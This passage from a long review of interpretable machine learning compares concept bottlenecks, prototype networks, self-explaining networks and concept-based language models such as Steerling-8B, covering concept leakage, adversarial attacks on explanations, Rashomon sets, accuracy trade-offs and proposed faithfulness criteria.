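Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the network's representation of it, *C<sub>j</sub>* is another concept and *Y* is the class. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. In the crow and raven example, the task leakage is one bit, because the score completely determines the species even though the true value of "black wings" gives no information about it.

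Researchers can only estimate these quantities in real networks, because the representations are continuous and often consist of many numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga lists five papers that try to quantify leakage, three of them from 2025. The usual evaluation of concept models includes none of these measures. It covers task accuracy, concept accuracy, and whether predictions improve when someone corrects the concepts.

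Mahinpei and colleagues used a simpler test, which needs concepts that are independent in the data. They used AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) to measure how well the score for one concept predicted the others. The AUC should be about 0.5 if nothing leaks. Their artificial data had three independent yes/no concepts, each true half the time, and the label was "yes" if at least two were true.

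In the next experiment, the bottleneck had only two of the three concepts. If these two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. If they disagree, the label depends on the missing concept, so one can only guess. The best possible accuracy from the two true values is therefore 75%, but jointly trained networks exceeded 90%. Each of the two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Even when the bottleneck included all three concepts, the scores predicted one another with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, so a complete set of concepts doesn't prevent leakage.

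### What it costs to remove leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the last step. The crow-and-raven network could then pass on the species only by giving the wrong answer about one species' wings, which would lower its concept accuracy. But if it answered correctly for both, its task accuracy would fall to 50%, the most that wing colour allows. For the 100 random concepts, using the true yes-or-no values instead of scores lowers accuracy from 92.4% to 78.3%.

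Sequential training has a smaller downside but, as the missing fours and fives show, doesn't stop leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tried two further remedies. One gave the network a spare variable for whatever the named concepts leave out. In the task with three independent concepts, the spare variable did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the two named scores still predicted it with AUCs of almost 0.7. The other remedy, concept whitening, removes correlations between concept variables. The researchers could still predict each concept from variables meant for the others, partly because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely.

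Espinosa Zarlenga, who has also designed several concept models, argues against trying to eliminate leakage. In practice, nobody can list and label every concept that a task needs, so a strict bottleneck will be inaccurate. An independently trained bottleneck with only 22 concepts classified 47.6% of the bird photographs correctly. A network that added 500 unnamed variables to the same 22 concepts classified 73.3% correctly.

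Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed information makes up for the missing concepts and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, training includes an extra loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The extra loss is the class loss after replacing all predicted concepts with their true values *c*, so the network has to make good use of corrections. Corrections considerably improved the predictions of the network with 500 unnamed variables when this loss was included, but hardly improved them otherwise. With the loss, the network's last layer also resembled that of the strict bottleneck. For the average species, 4.31 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both networks, compared with 2.01 without the extra loss. Two strict bottlenecks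 trained from different starting points shared 4.45.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing as a defence of the explanations. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while hundreds of smaller weights on other variables account for the extra 26 points of accuracy, and a person who sees only the concepts doesn't learn what those variables contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete set of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse explaining a model's prediction with explaining the correct answer. A strict bottleneck with 22 concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its prediction depends only on those 22 values, whether or not it is correct.

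Espinosa Zarlenga also found that the leaky network scored at least as well as the strict one on the usual measures. It was far more accurate, responded better to corrections and predicted the concepts almost as well (a mean AUC of 93.65%, against 93.90% for the strict network). The paper treats this as a sign that such a network is no less interpretable, but it may equally mean that those measures can't detect the difference.

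If a model must use unnamed information, its design can at least make the amount measurable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Each of its output scores is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. With more computing power for training, more of the prediction went through the concepts, and the concepts matched their human-readable labels better. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

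Even if the parts sum exactly, a named part may contain more than its name implies. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier design that encourages the unnamed part to be orthogonal to the named concepts, so that the two carry different information. This is useful, but the two may still be dependent, as variables were after concept whitening removed the correlation between them.

### Similar to the network but not to people

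Prototype networks have no concept names, but their prototype images serve as labels. Chen and colleagues, who designed ProtoPNet, checked these labels by finding the image patches closest to a prototype. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally all show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses for one prototype and the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers for another.

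In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a stronger condition is necessary. The network should rate two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. Otherwise, people would have to understand the network's internal numbers to know why it matched the patches, and those numbers come from an opaque image network. The researchers tested both directions of the condition on ProtoPNet.

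The "head on stomach" experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. The researchers then searched for changes to some of the pixels that would make the same prototype match somewhere else. They limited each change to 8/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still named the correct species.

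To measure how often this works, they tried to move the match of each of the five most similar prototypes in 200 photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if any of the five moved, which happened for 99.5% of the photographs with one image network and 93.0% with another. Five chances per photograph make success easier, and such carefully designed noise wouldn't occur by accident. Still, the experiment shows that a high similarity score with a head prototype doesn't guarantee that the patch looks like a head.

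Their other experiment is closer to ordinary use. They applied strong JPEG compression to all the training pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. When they removed this barely visible compression from a test picture, its similarities to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the patches looked the same to people. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression, but its explanations showed only parts of birds.

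Accuracy would have hidden this problem if the test pictures had come from the same two sources. On test pictures with the same pattern of compression, the network's accuracy was 80.19%. A network with the same architecture, trained and tested on ordinary pictures, reached only 75.75%, though its explanations were less misleading. The compression probably helped because it indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to. On the original test pictures, the first network's accuracy fell to 44.75%.

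Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to fix both problems. Compressing random training pictures of every species made the similarities much less erratic, and the network's accuracy was 74.7% on the partly compressed test pictures and 76.3% on the originals. Training on deliberately perturbed pictures lowered the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. They present their results as a call for caution rather than a case against prototypes, and they worry most about medical images, where people may not notice that a match makes no sense.

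### Boxes around the wrong pixels

Even a sensible match may not come from the pixels inside the box that people see. ProtoPNet compares a prototype with one cell of a coarse grid, but the numbers in that cell can depend on a much larger part of the picture. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test for this by changing only pixels outside the box:

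1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity to the picture and draw the usual box around the match.
2. Search for changes outside the box that lower the similarity as much as possible.
3. Measure how far the similarity falls, how much the box moves, and how many prototypes of other classes now score higher.

If the match came only from pixels inside the box, the search would fail and nothing would change. The results below are for the bird photographs. The movement of the box is 100% minus the overlap between its old and new positions, so 0% means it stayed in place.

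| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy after the changes | Fall in similarity | Movement of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.4% | 68.2% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| TesNet | 81.6% | 75.8% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| ProtoPool | 80.8% | 76.0% | 11.2% | 31.8% |
| ProtoTree | 82.5% | 70.4% | 6.5% | 27.7% |

TesNet and ProtoTree differ by less than one point in accuracy on the original pictures. But changes outside the box, which the explanation implies are irrelevant to the match, lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by 12 points and TesNet's by about six. In ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 prototypes of other classes overtook the original one, compared with 2.9 in TesNet. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet is more robust because it calculates similarity differently.

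These researchers, several of whom also designed ProtoPool, propose a remedy. During training, the network processes each picture twice, once in full and once with everything outside the matched region hidden, and is penalized if the two similarities differ. They also cover random parts of the training pictures. For ProtoPNet, the remedy cut the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% and left accuracy practically unchanged at 76.5%. On photographs of cars, the fall went from 28.4% to 1.3%, and accuracy from 88.1% to 88.0%. The second pass makes training about 40% slower. ProtoPool itself improved least, and its box still moved by 30%.

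This remedy takes much less work than the one for the head-on-stomach problem. With it, a developer could also have two equally accurate versions of ProtoPNet, only one of which has boxes that largely contain what produced the match.

The shape of the box can also mislead people. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show a prototype that responds to scattered patches of background, but the rectangle around those patches also includes the bird. They instead outline only the area where the response is strong. This locates the response more accurately but doesn't identify which pixels caused it.

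ProtoVAE decodes its prototypes into images instead of borrowing patches from training pictures. Gautam and colleagues report that it reached 84.6% accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, against 67.8% for ProtoPNet and 83.9% for an ordinary network. The decoded prototypes are blurry, especially for complex photographs. Gautam and colleagues take the blur as a sign that each prototype represents a group of images, but it can't make the prototypes easier to recognise. ProtoVAE also relies on layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc explanation method, to show which pixels made an input similar to a prototype, so its design doesn't guarantee that this part of the explanation is faithful.

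### What people do with prototype explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants to test whether explanations help people recognise a model's mistakes. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct one. The researchers used bird species as the classes and hid their names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they tested Grad-CAM, which produces post-hoc heat maps, and BagNet, a self-explaining network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

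| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only correct predictions, and guessing would give 25%. Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They believed the smallest share with ProtoPNet, so its explanations contained some useful information. But when participants chose among four classes, the post-hoc heat maps helped them more than any self-explaining design. When the model was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing.

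Kim and colleagues attribute participants' trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. However, no group judged predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much of this trust the explanations created. It also doesn't test faithfulness directly, since an explanation can convince people that a wrong prediction is right even when it faithfully describes how the network made that prediction.

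Their comparison of similarity judgements is more relevant to the prototype pictures. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. The correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and the researchers found no statistically significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so difficulty with decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor results.

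Davoodi and colleagues object to this design because people may interpret the points of a rating scale differently, the rectangles may cover more than the network responded to, and the studies hid the similarity values that the networks use. These criticisms are fair and could explain some of the weak correlation, but Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch without asking anyone for ratings.

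In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues asked people simpler questions, such as which of two prototypes is easier to understand, and drew more precise outlines. They also separated three requirements: the prototype must be recognisable, it must resemble the matching region, and the decision based on it must make sense. They compared the explanations of six prototype networks on three sets of images, after training almost all the networks to at least 70% accuracy. Despite such work, *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, finds that these networks are still not considered a valuable alternative to post-hoc methods.

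Users may nevertheless be willing to give up accuracy for explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants valued explanations more in high-risk uses, even though the explanations they had just seen often failed to help them spot mistakes.

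## How accuracy and explanation quality vary together

Participants in that last study would give up some accuracy for explanations, but the amount of accuracy a network loses is a poor measure of how good its explanations are. Two networks can be equally accurate even if only one has explanations worth reading. Building an explanation into a network can lower its accuracy a lot, a little or not at all, and a small loss may just mean that the explanation hardly constrains the network.

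### Steadier explanations at nearly the same accuracy

SENN penalizes unstable weights mainly to improve its explanations. Raising the penalty's strength, *λ*, from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy on handwritten digits only from 99.11% to 98.7%, or about 41 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that a *λ* of just 0.0002 already made the explanations noticeably steadier.

To measure stability, they look for the worst case near each input:

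$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\|\theta(x_i)-\theta(x_j)\|_2}{\|h(x_i)-h(x_j)\|_2}$$

Here *B<sub>ε</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) contains all inputs within a distance *ε* of *x<sub>i</sub>*. The formula finds the largest change in the weights *θ* relative to the change in the concept values *h* among these inputs, so low values are good.

The earlier picture of a 7 had concept values of 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a score of 1.1. If a little noise raises the first concept value to 0.81 and the weights change to 0.5 and 1.4, the score is still about 1.1, so the prediction stays the same. But the loop now counts in favour of a 7 instead of against it, and the ratio is 2.83 / 0.01 = 283. If the first weight had only moved from 2 to 1.99 and the second had not changed, the ratio would have been 1, but accuracy would have been the same.

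For post-hoc methods, feature scores replace the weights and the raw input replaces the concepts. SENN was far more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods tested. The comparison probably understates SENN's lead, because the researchers could use gradients to search for its worst case. They had to search for the other methods' worst cases by trial and error, with only 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the rest, so they may have missed worse ones.

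Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested SENN on tabular datasets, including one of defendants and their COMPAS risk scores. They describe a trade-off between stability and accuracy on these datasets, but the stability penalty often raised both, probably because it also reduced overfitting. In one example, two defendants had identical records except for race. The network trained with the penalty explained its two predictions consistently, and the one trained without it did not. A developer who chose the penalty's weight, *λ*, by accuracy, without looking at any explanations, would sometimes pick a stable network and sometimes an unstable one.

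### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

This stability measure divides by the change in the concepts, so if slight noise completely changes the concept values, the denominator is large and the network looks stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploit this weakness in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* by searching for small changes to an image that alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class.

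For SENN, they start with an image *x* of one digit and a target image *x<sub>t</sub>* of another, and look for a nearby image *x*\* that minimises

$$\|h(x^*)-h(x_t)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathcal L_y\big(f(x^*),y\big)$$

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of the target. The second is the classification loss, which keeps the network classifying the image as the original digit *y*. Here *λ* only balances the two terms. In one example, a slightly altered 9 had nearly the same concept values as a 2, and the network still classified it as a 9. The attack worked across the test set, typically bringing an altered image's concept values closer to those of a different digit than an ordinary image's are to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

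The weights hardly moved, which surprised the researchers. But the concepts changed a great deal, so the stability ratio between the original and the altered image would be excellent.

Their other target, PrototypeDL, is a forerunner of ProtoPNet that compares a whole image with 15 stored prototypes. Its weights are the same for every input, so its stability ratio is always zero, the best possible value. Yet its explanations were also easy to change. One image of a 2 had distances of 0.23 and 0.34 to the two prototypes of a 2. After the attack, these distances rose to 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94. The network still answered "2", which is possible because its last layer takes a weighted sum of all 15 distances instead of picking the closest prototype. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since it shows the exact distances that layer used. But a person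 who sees that the image is closest to a 0 will not understand why the network answered "2".

These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about ten times the limit in the head-on-stomach experiment, and such noise would not arise by accident. The results therefore mainly show that stable weights don't guarantee stable explanations. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash suggest training on attacked images or adding a stability condition for the concepts themselves. Measuring accuracy could not have revealed the problem, since the attack is designed to keep the predictions the same.

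### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Explanations can also differ because the models do. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about as well as the best one. Its name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. If 𝓕 is the class of models under consideration, *L* the loss and *f*\* the best model, then

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

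Madsen and colleagues review research showing that sets of similarly accurate models are large in practice, and that a feature's importance can vary substantially between models in the same set. In one cited study, models with almost identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs. Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes only the model from one training run, and another run might have produced an equally accurate model that makes its predictions differently.

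Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, study whether post-hoc feature scores on tabular data can help people tell such models apart. They define a Rashomon set more narrowly, requiring the models to make similar predictions and not just perform equally well. In their view, a good measure of explanation quality should favour different explanations for models that work differently.

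Some common measures of explanation quality check only whether an explanation gives the features the same order and signs as a fixed reference, which for a linear model is usually its coefficients. Suppose one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature matters 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and 1.7 times as much in the other, but any given explanation gets the same score for both.

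Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest scores in the explanation of one input.
2. Find the *k* records in the dataset that are most similar to this input on those features alone.
3. Guess the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input, and report the share of correct guesses.

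AXE resembles accuracy, but it compares the guesses with the model's predictions instead of the true labels. It also uses no artificial inputs, which helps against a known form of cheating. A model can base its predictions on race or sex for real records but switch to a harmless feature for the odd-looking records that LIME or SHAP generate. The explanation then names the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit and crime, and compared the scores of explanations that named the real feature with those of explanations that named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models. A measure based on altering the supposedly important features failed for three, and one based on altering the unimportant features failed for seven. For one model trained on the COMPAS data, AXE gave 0.968 to the explanation that named race and 0.761 to the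 one that named the decoy.

These cases were easy in one respect, since each model used a single feature, which was therefore also the best predictor of its output. AXE depends only on the records and the model's outputs for them, so if two models agree on every record, a given explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses race and the other uses a feature that happens to coincide with race in those records. Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ somewhere. Distinguishing models that agree on all the data requires testing them on other inputs or examining their internals.

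A self-explaining network is easier to inspect. Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts also narrows the Rashomon set, because every training run has to express its predictions in the same concepts. This makes explanations from different runs comparable, but two runs could still disagree, for example by giving "wing colour" opposite signs.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

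Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large, meaning that many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for structured data with meaningful features. In her experience, simple models often match neural networks on such data once it is well prepared. She adds that interpretability may even raise accuracy, because people who can read a model notice and fix problems in their data.

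The loan data support her, since the additive model was at least as accurate as the ordinary neural networks. But her Rashomon argument is only that a small and accurate model probably exists, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of how well interpretable models predict. The researchers tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for classification (four appear in both groups) on 216 real tabular datasets. For classification, there was no stable ranking. Explainable boosting machines, which add up learned curves much as neural additive models do, had a slight lead, and naive Bayes did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that the best choice depended on the dataset, and the researchers could not predict it from the dataset's size, noise or class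 balance.

The main drawback was longer training time, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". One method searches for the smallest accurate decision tree instead of building one greedily. It produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. A neural additive model was the slowest classifier to train.

The benchmark has no opaque models, so it can't measure how much accuracy people lose by choosing a readable one. It is indirect evidence for Rudin, because the more flexible classifiers did not pull clearly ahead of the simple ones, as they should have if extra flexibility mattered much on these tables. More flexible models did pull ahead when the task was to predict a number. Boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas ranked highest, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. Billa and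 colleagues also cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, though it covered fewer kinds of interpretable model.

### The same task with and without a built-in explanation

Tables with meaningful columns are the best case for Rudin's claim. For images and text, the most useful evidence comes from comparing a self-explaining network with an ordinary network of similar design. Several of the studies described earlier allow this:

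| Self-explaining network | Task | Ordinary network | Self-explaining network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Bird species | 82.5% | 80.1% | −2.4 |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential training | Bird species | 82.5% | 75.7% | −6.8 |
| ProtoVAE | Small colour photographs | 83.9% | 84.6% | +0.7 |
| REAL-X | Handwritten digits | 97.8% | 93.8% | −4.0 |
| REAL-X | Chest x-rays | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 |

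Böhle, Fritz and Schiele also report that B-cos versions of standard image networks perform similarly to the originals on ImageNet. Making a network self-explaining thus usually lowers its accuracy by a few points, and sometimes not at all.

However, a network that loses less accuracy can have worse explanations. Joint training loses less accuracy than sequential training partly because it allows more concept leakage. On the handwritten digits, L2X lost only 1.8 points, less than half as much as REAL-X. But L2X encoded the digit in the position of a single pixel, while the pixels REAL-X selected were informative.

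Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, show how this can affect a developer's choice of settings. Their networks read the log of a business process, such as the handling of a support ticket, and predict the next step. They took an existing recurrent network and gave it an extra output that marks a subset of the input features as the explanation. During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, the marked features keep their values and random values replace the rest. The loss is

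$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}+\xi\,\|f_E(x)\|_1$$

*L*<sub>pred</sub> is the original network's loss, and *L*<sub>faith</sub> is high if the second pass gives a different prediction. The last term, which contains the explanation output *f<sub>E</sub>*, keeps the explanation short. Strictly speaking, this isn't a self-explaining network, because it doesn't compute its prediction from the marked features. But it learns to predict and explain jointly, and the researchers report both accuracy and explanation quality. In the table, "sufficient" is the share of explanations that preserved the prediction when random values replaced all unmarked features.

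| Event log | Ordinary network: accuracy | Any *ξ*: accuracy / sufficient | Small *ξ* only: accuracy / sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 66.9% | 79.9% / 41.4% | 73.0% / 73.7% |
| Loan applications | 77.9% | 77.1% / 63.5% | 77.1% / 63.5% |
| IT incidents | 69.2% | 70.9% / 48.0% | 68.9% / 60.6% |
| Loan offers | 75.5% | 71.8% / 67.4% | 71.4% / 80.8% |

The network with explanations was more accurate than the ordinary network on two logs and less accurate on the other two. Its 13-point gain on support tickets is probably partly due to tuning, since the researchers tried 30 combinations of settings for their own network and apparently kept a fixed learning rate for the ordinary one.

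The last two columns show that wherever the two choices of *ξ* gave different networks, the more accurate network's explanations were sufficient less often. On support tickets, a developer who picked the version with 79.9% accuracy would get explanations that are insufficient more often than not. Part of the difference is due to length. With a small *ξ*, the average explanation grew from 16 to 23 features, and a larger subset is more likely to be sufficient.

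Bassan and colleagues also ran Anchors, a post-hoc method that searches for sufficient subsets, on the ordinary networks. It found a sufficient explanation within ten minutes for 2% to 16% of the predictions, depending on the log. Their own networks produced one in a few milliseconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only their own networks had trained on inputs with randomly replaced features. Hase and colleagues showed that such training alone can change faithfulness scores a great deal.

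### A language model with built-in concepts

Experiments on bird photographs and support tickets provide little evidence about whether the loss in accuracy grows as networks get larger. Madsen and colleagues tested this for language models. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models and so has a commercial interest in the loss being small. They inserted a concept module between the main network and the final layer that scores the possible next words. They trained two types of language model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blanks, each with and without the module.

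For both left-to-right and blank-filling models, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets spanning a roughly thousandfold range. They estimated the lowest loss that each budget *C* allows and fitted a power law, *L*\*(*C*) = *a C<sup>α</sup>*. The exponent *α* is negative, and a more negative value means that loss falls faster as compute grows. Adding the module changed *α* from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for blank-filling ones. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module has a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. This is plausible because the module's share of the parameters shrinks quickly, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in one with 8 billion.

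The fits are less reliable for measuring how much the module hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues don't believe the new exponents' implication that models with the module improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. They attribute the steep curve to the concept list, which is far too big for the smallest models and makes them perform badly. Another fit estimates that, with unlimited parameters and data, left-to-right models would have a remaining loss of 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it, although constraining a model can't make the text itself more predictable. The experiments are evidence against a performance penalty that grows steeply, but they don't show exactly how much performance a very large model would lose.

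Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. These are the benchmark averages behind the earlier comparison with models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Average, base version | Average, after instruction training |
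|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. The base version's score is about 11% below the average of its peers, which include Gemma 1 7B at 60.4. The company reports this gap as about 10%. For the version trained to follow instructions, the gap is about 26%. Neither figure shows how much interpretability lowers the score, because the models also differ in their training data and compute. A fair test would need an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way but without the concept module.

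Capability and interpretability also did not always rise together during training. The share of the output scores that came through the concept module rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but from about the midpoint, results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. Madsen and colleagues blame a training schedule that hid too many words. They corrected this and improved the data in a shorter second phase, during which MMLU rose from about 30% to 46% and the concept share rose to 0.88. Training to follow instructions raised the share slightly, to 0.89, but made the named and unnamed concepts overlap more.

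Different measures of interpretability improved with different factors. Larger models were better at detecting the right concepts and keeping named concepts separate from unnamed ones, while more training text mainly helped each concept favour words that matched its label. No single split of a compute budget between model size and training text was best for every measure, so saying that interpretability improves with scale is a simplification even for this one design.

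### Readable weights cost more

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also tried to make the inside of a language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually kept fewer until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, so people have a chance of tracing them.

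These models don't produce explanations themselves. To find out how a model does a task, the researchers look for its circuit, the smallest part that can still do the task when the activity of everything else is frozen at its average. They used 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for that task has just 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies this information to the end of the text.

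A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss on the training task. This is another case where two models perform equally well but differ greatly in readability. The circuits also passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. Freezing everything outside a circuit left the model's performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuit's few nodes severely damaged it.

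Another circuit revealed a weakness in how the model kept track of nested lists. The model averaged a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, which a test set of short lists would not have revealed, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same ones.

With the total number of parameters held fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. A larger model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial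 fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists the need for much more compute and the difficulty of scaling up as the method's main limits.

The two groups' results can both hold because the groups constrain very different amounts of the model. Steerling-8B has to express its output through concepts, but the large network that computes those concepts is as opaque as any other. Gao and colleagues restrict every weight. It makes sense that the penalty is small when only the last step has to be readable and large when the whole computation does.

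Guide Labs faced the same trade-off in designing Steerling-8B. Removing the unexplained remainder from the model's output scores would have forced the entire prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but capability fell so much that they kept the remainder.

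## Criteria to use alongside accuracy

Madsen and colleagues kept the unexplained remainder in Steerling-8B, so its concepts account for only part of each prediction, and that share needs to be measured. They include it in the five conditions they propose for calling a model inherently interpretable. Accuracy is not among the five, but they measure it separately to make sure that a model hasn't become interpretable by discarding useful information.

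### Five conditions

The conditions apply to one kind of explanation and one set of interventions (deliberate changes such as masking a word or setting a concept to zero). Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

- Nativeness: the explained variables take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts how an intervention will change the output.
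- Validity: training prepared the model for these interventions.
- Interpretation: the description that people see is accurate about what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the developers report the rest.

Agreement has a precise form. If an intervention changes an output score by Δ*ℓ*, and the explanation alone implied a change of Δ̂*ℓ*, then

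$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

must hold for a stated tolerance *ξ*. Nativeness is the first premise of the argument that accuracy is enough, so the other four conditions all ask for something more.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly describes a variable's effect on the output. They group interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness, which concerns what the variable means to people and whether it explains enough of the output to be useful. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. If this variable adds 2 to a score, removing it lowers the score by exactly 2, so the explanation states the effect correctly even though the label is incomplete. Concept leakage is therefore a semantic failure that can't be detected by checking the arithmetic.

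A label can also be wrong in a way no ordinary test set would expose. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron causes it to choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model is biased in the first case but not in the second. Held-out examples from the same data can't show which label is right, so Lee and colleagues want interpretations tested on inputs where only one of the two applies.

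The design of a network can secure some of the conditions, but not all:

| Condition | What the design can secure | What still needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | All of it, if the prediction uses the variables | Nothing |
| Agreement | Exact predictions for edits to one term of a sum | Edits earlier in the network |
| Validity | Training that includes the altered inputs | How well the model handles them |
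| Interpretation | Labels to train towards | Whether the variables match the labels |
| Coverage | A share of 100%, if there is no remainder | The share, if there is a remainder |

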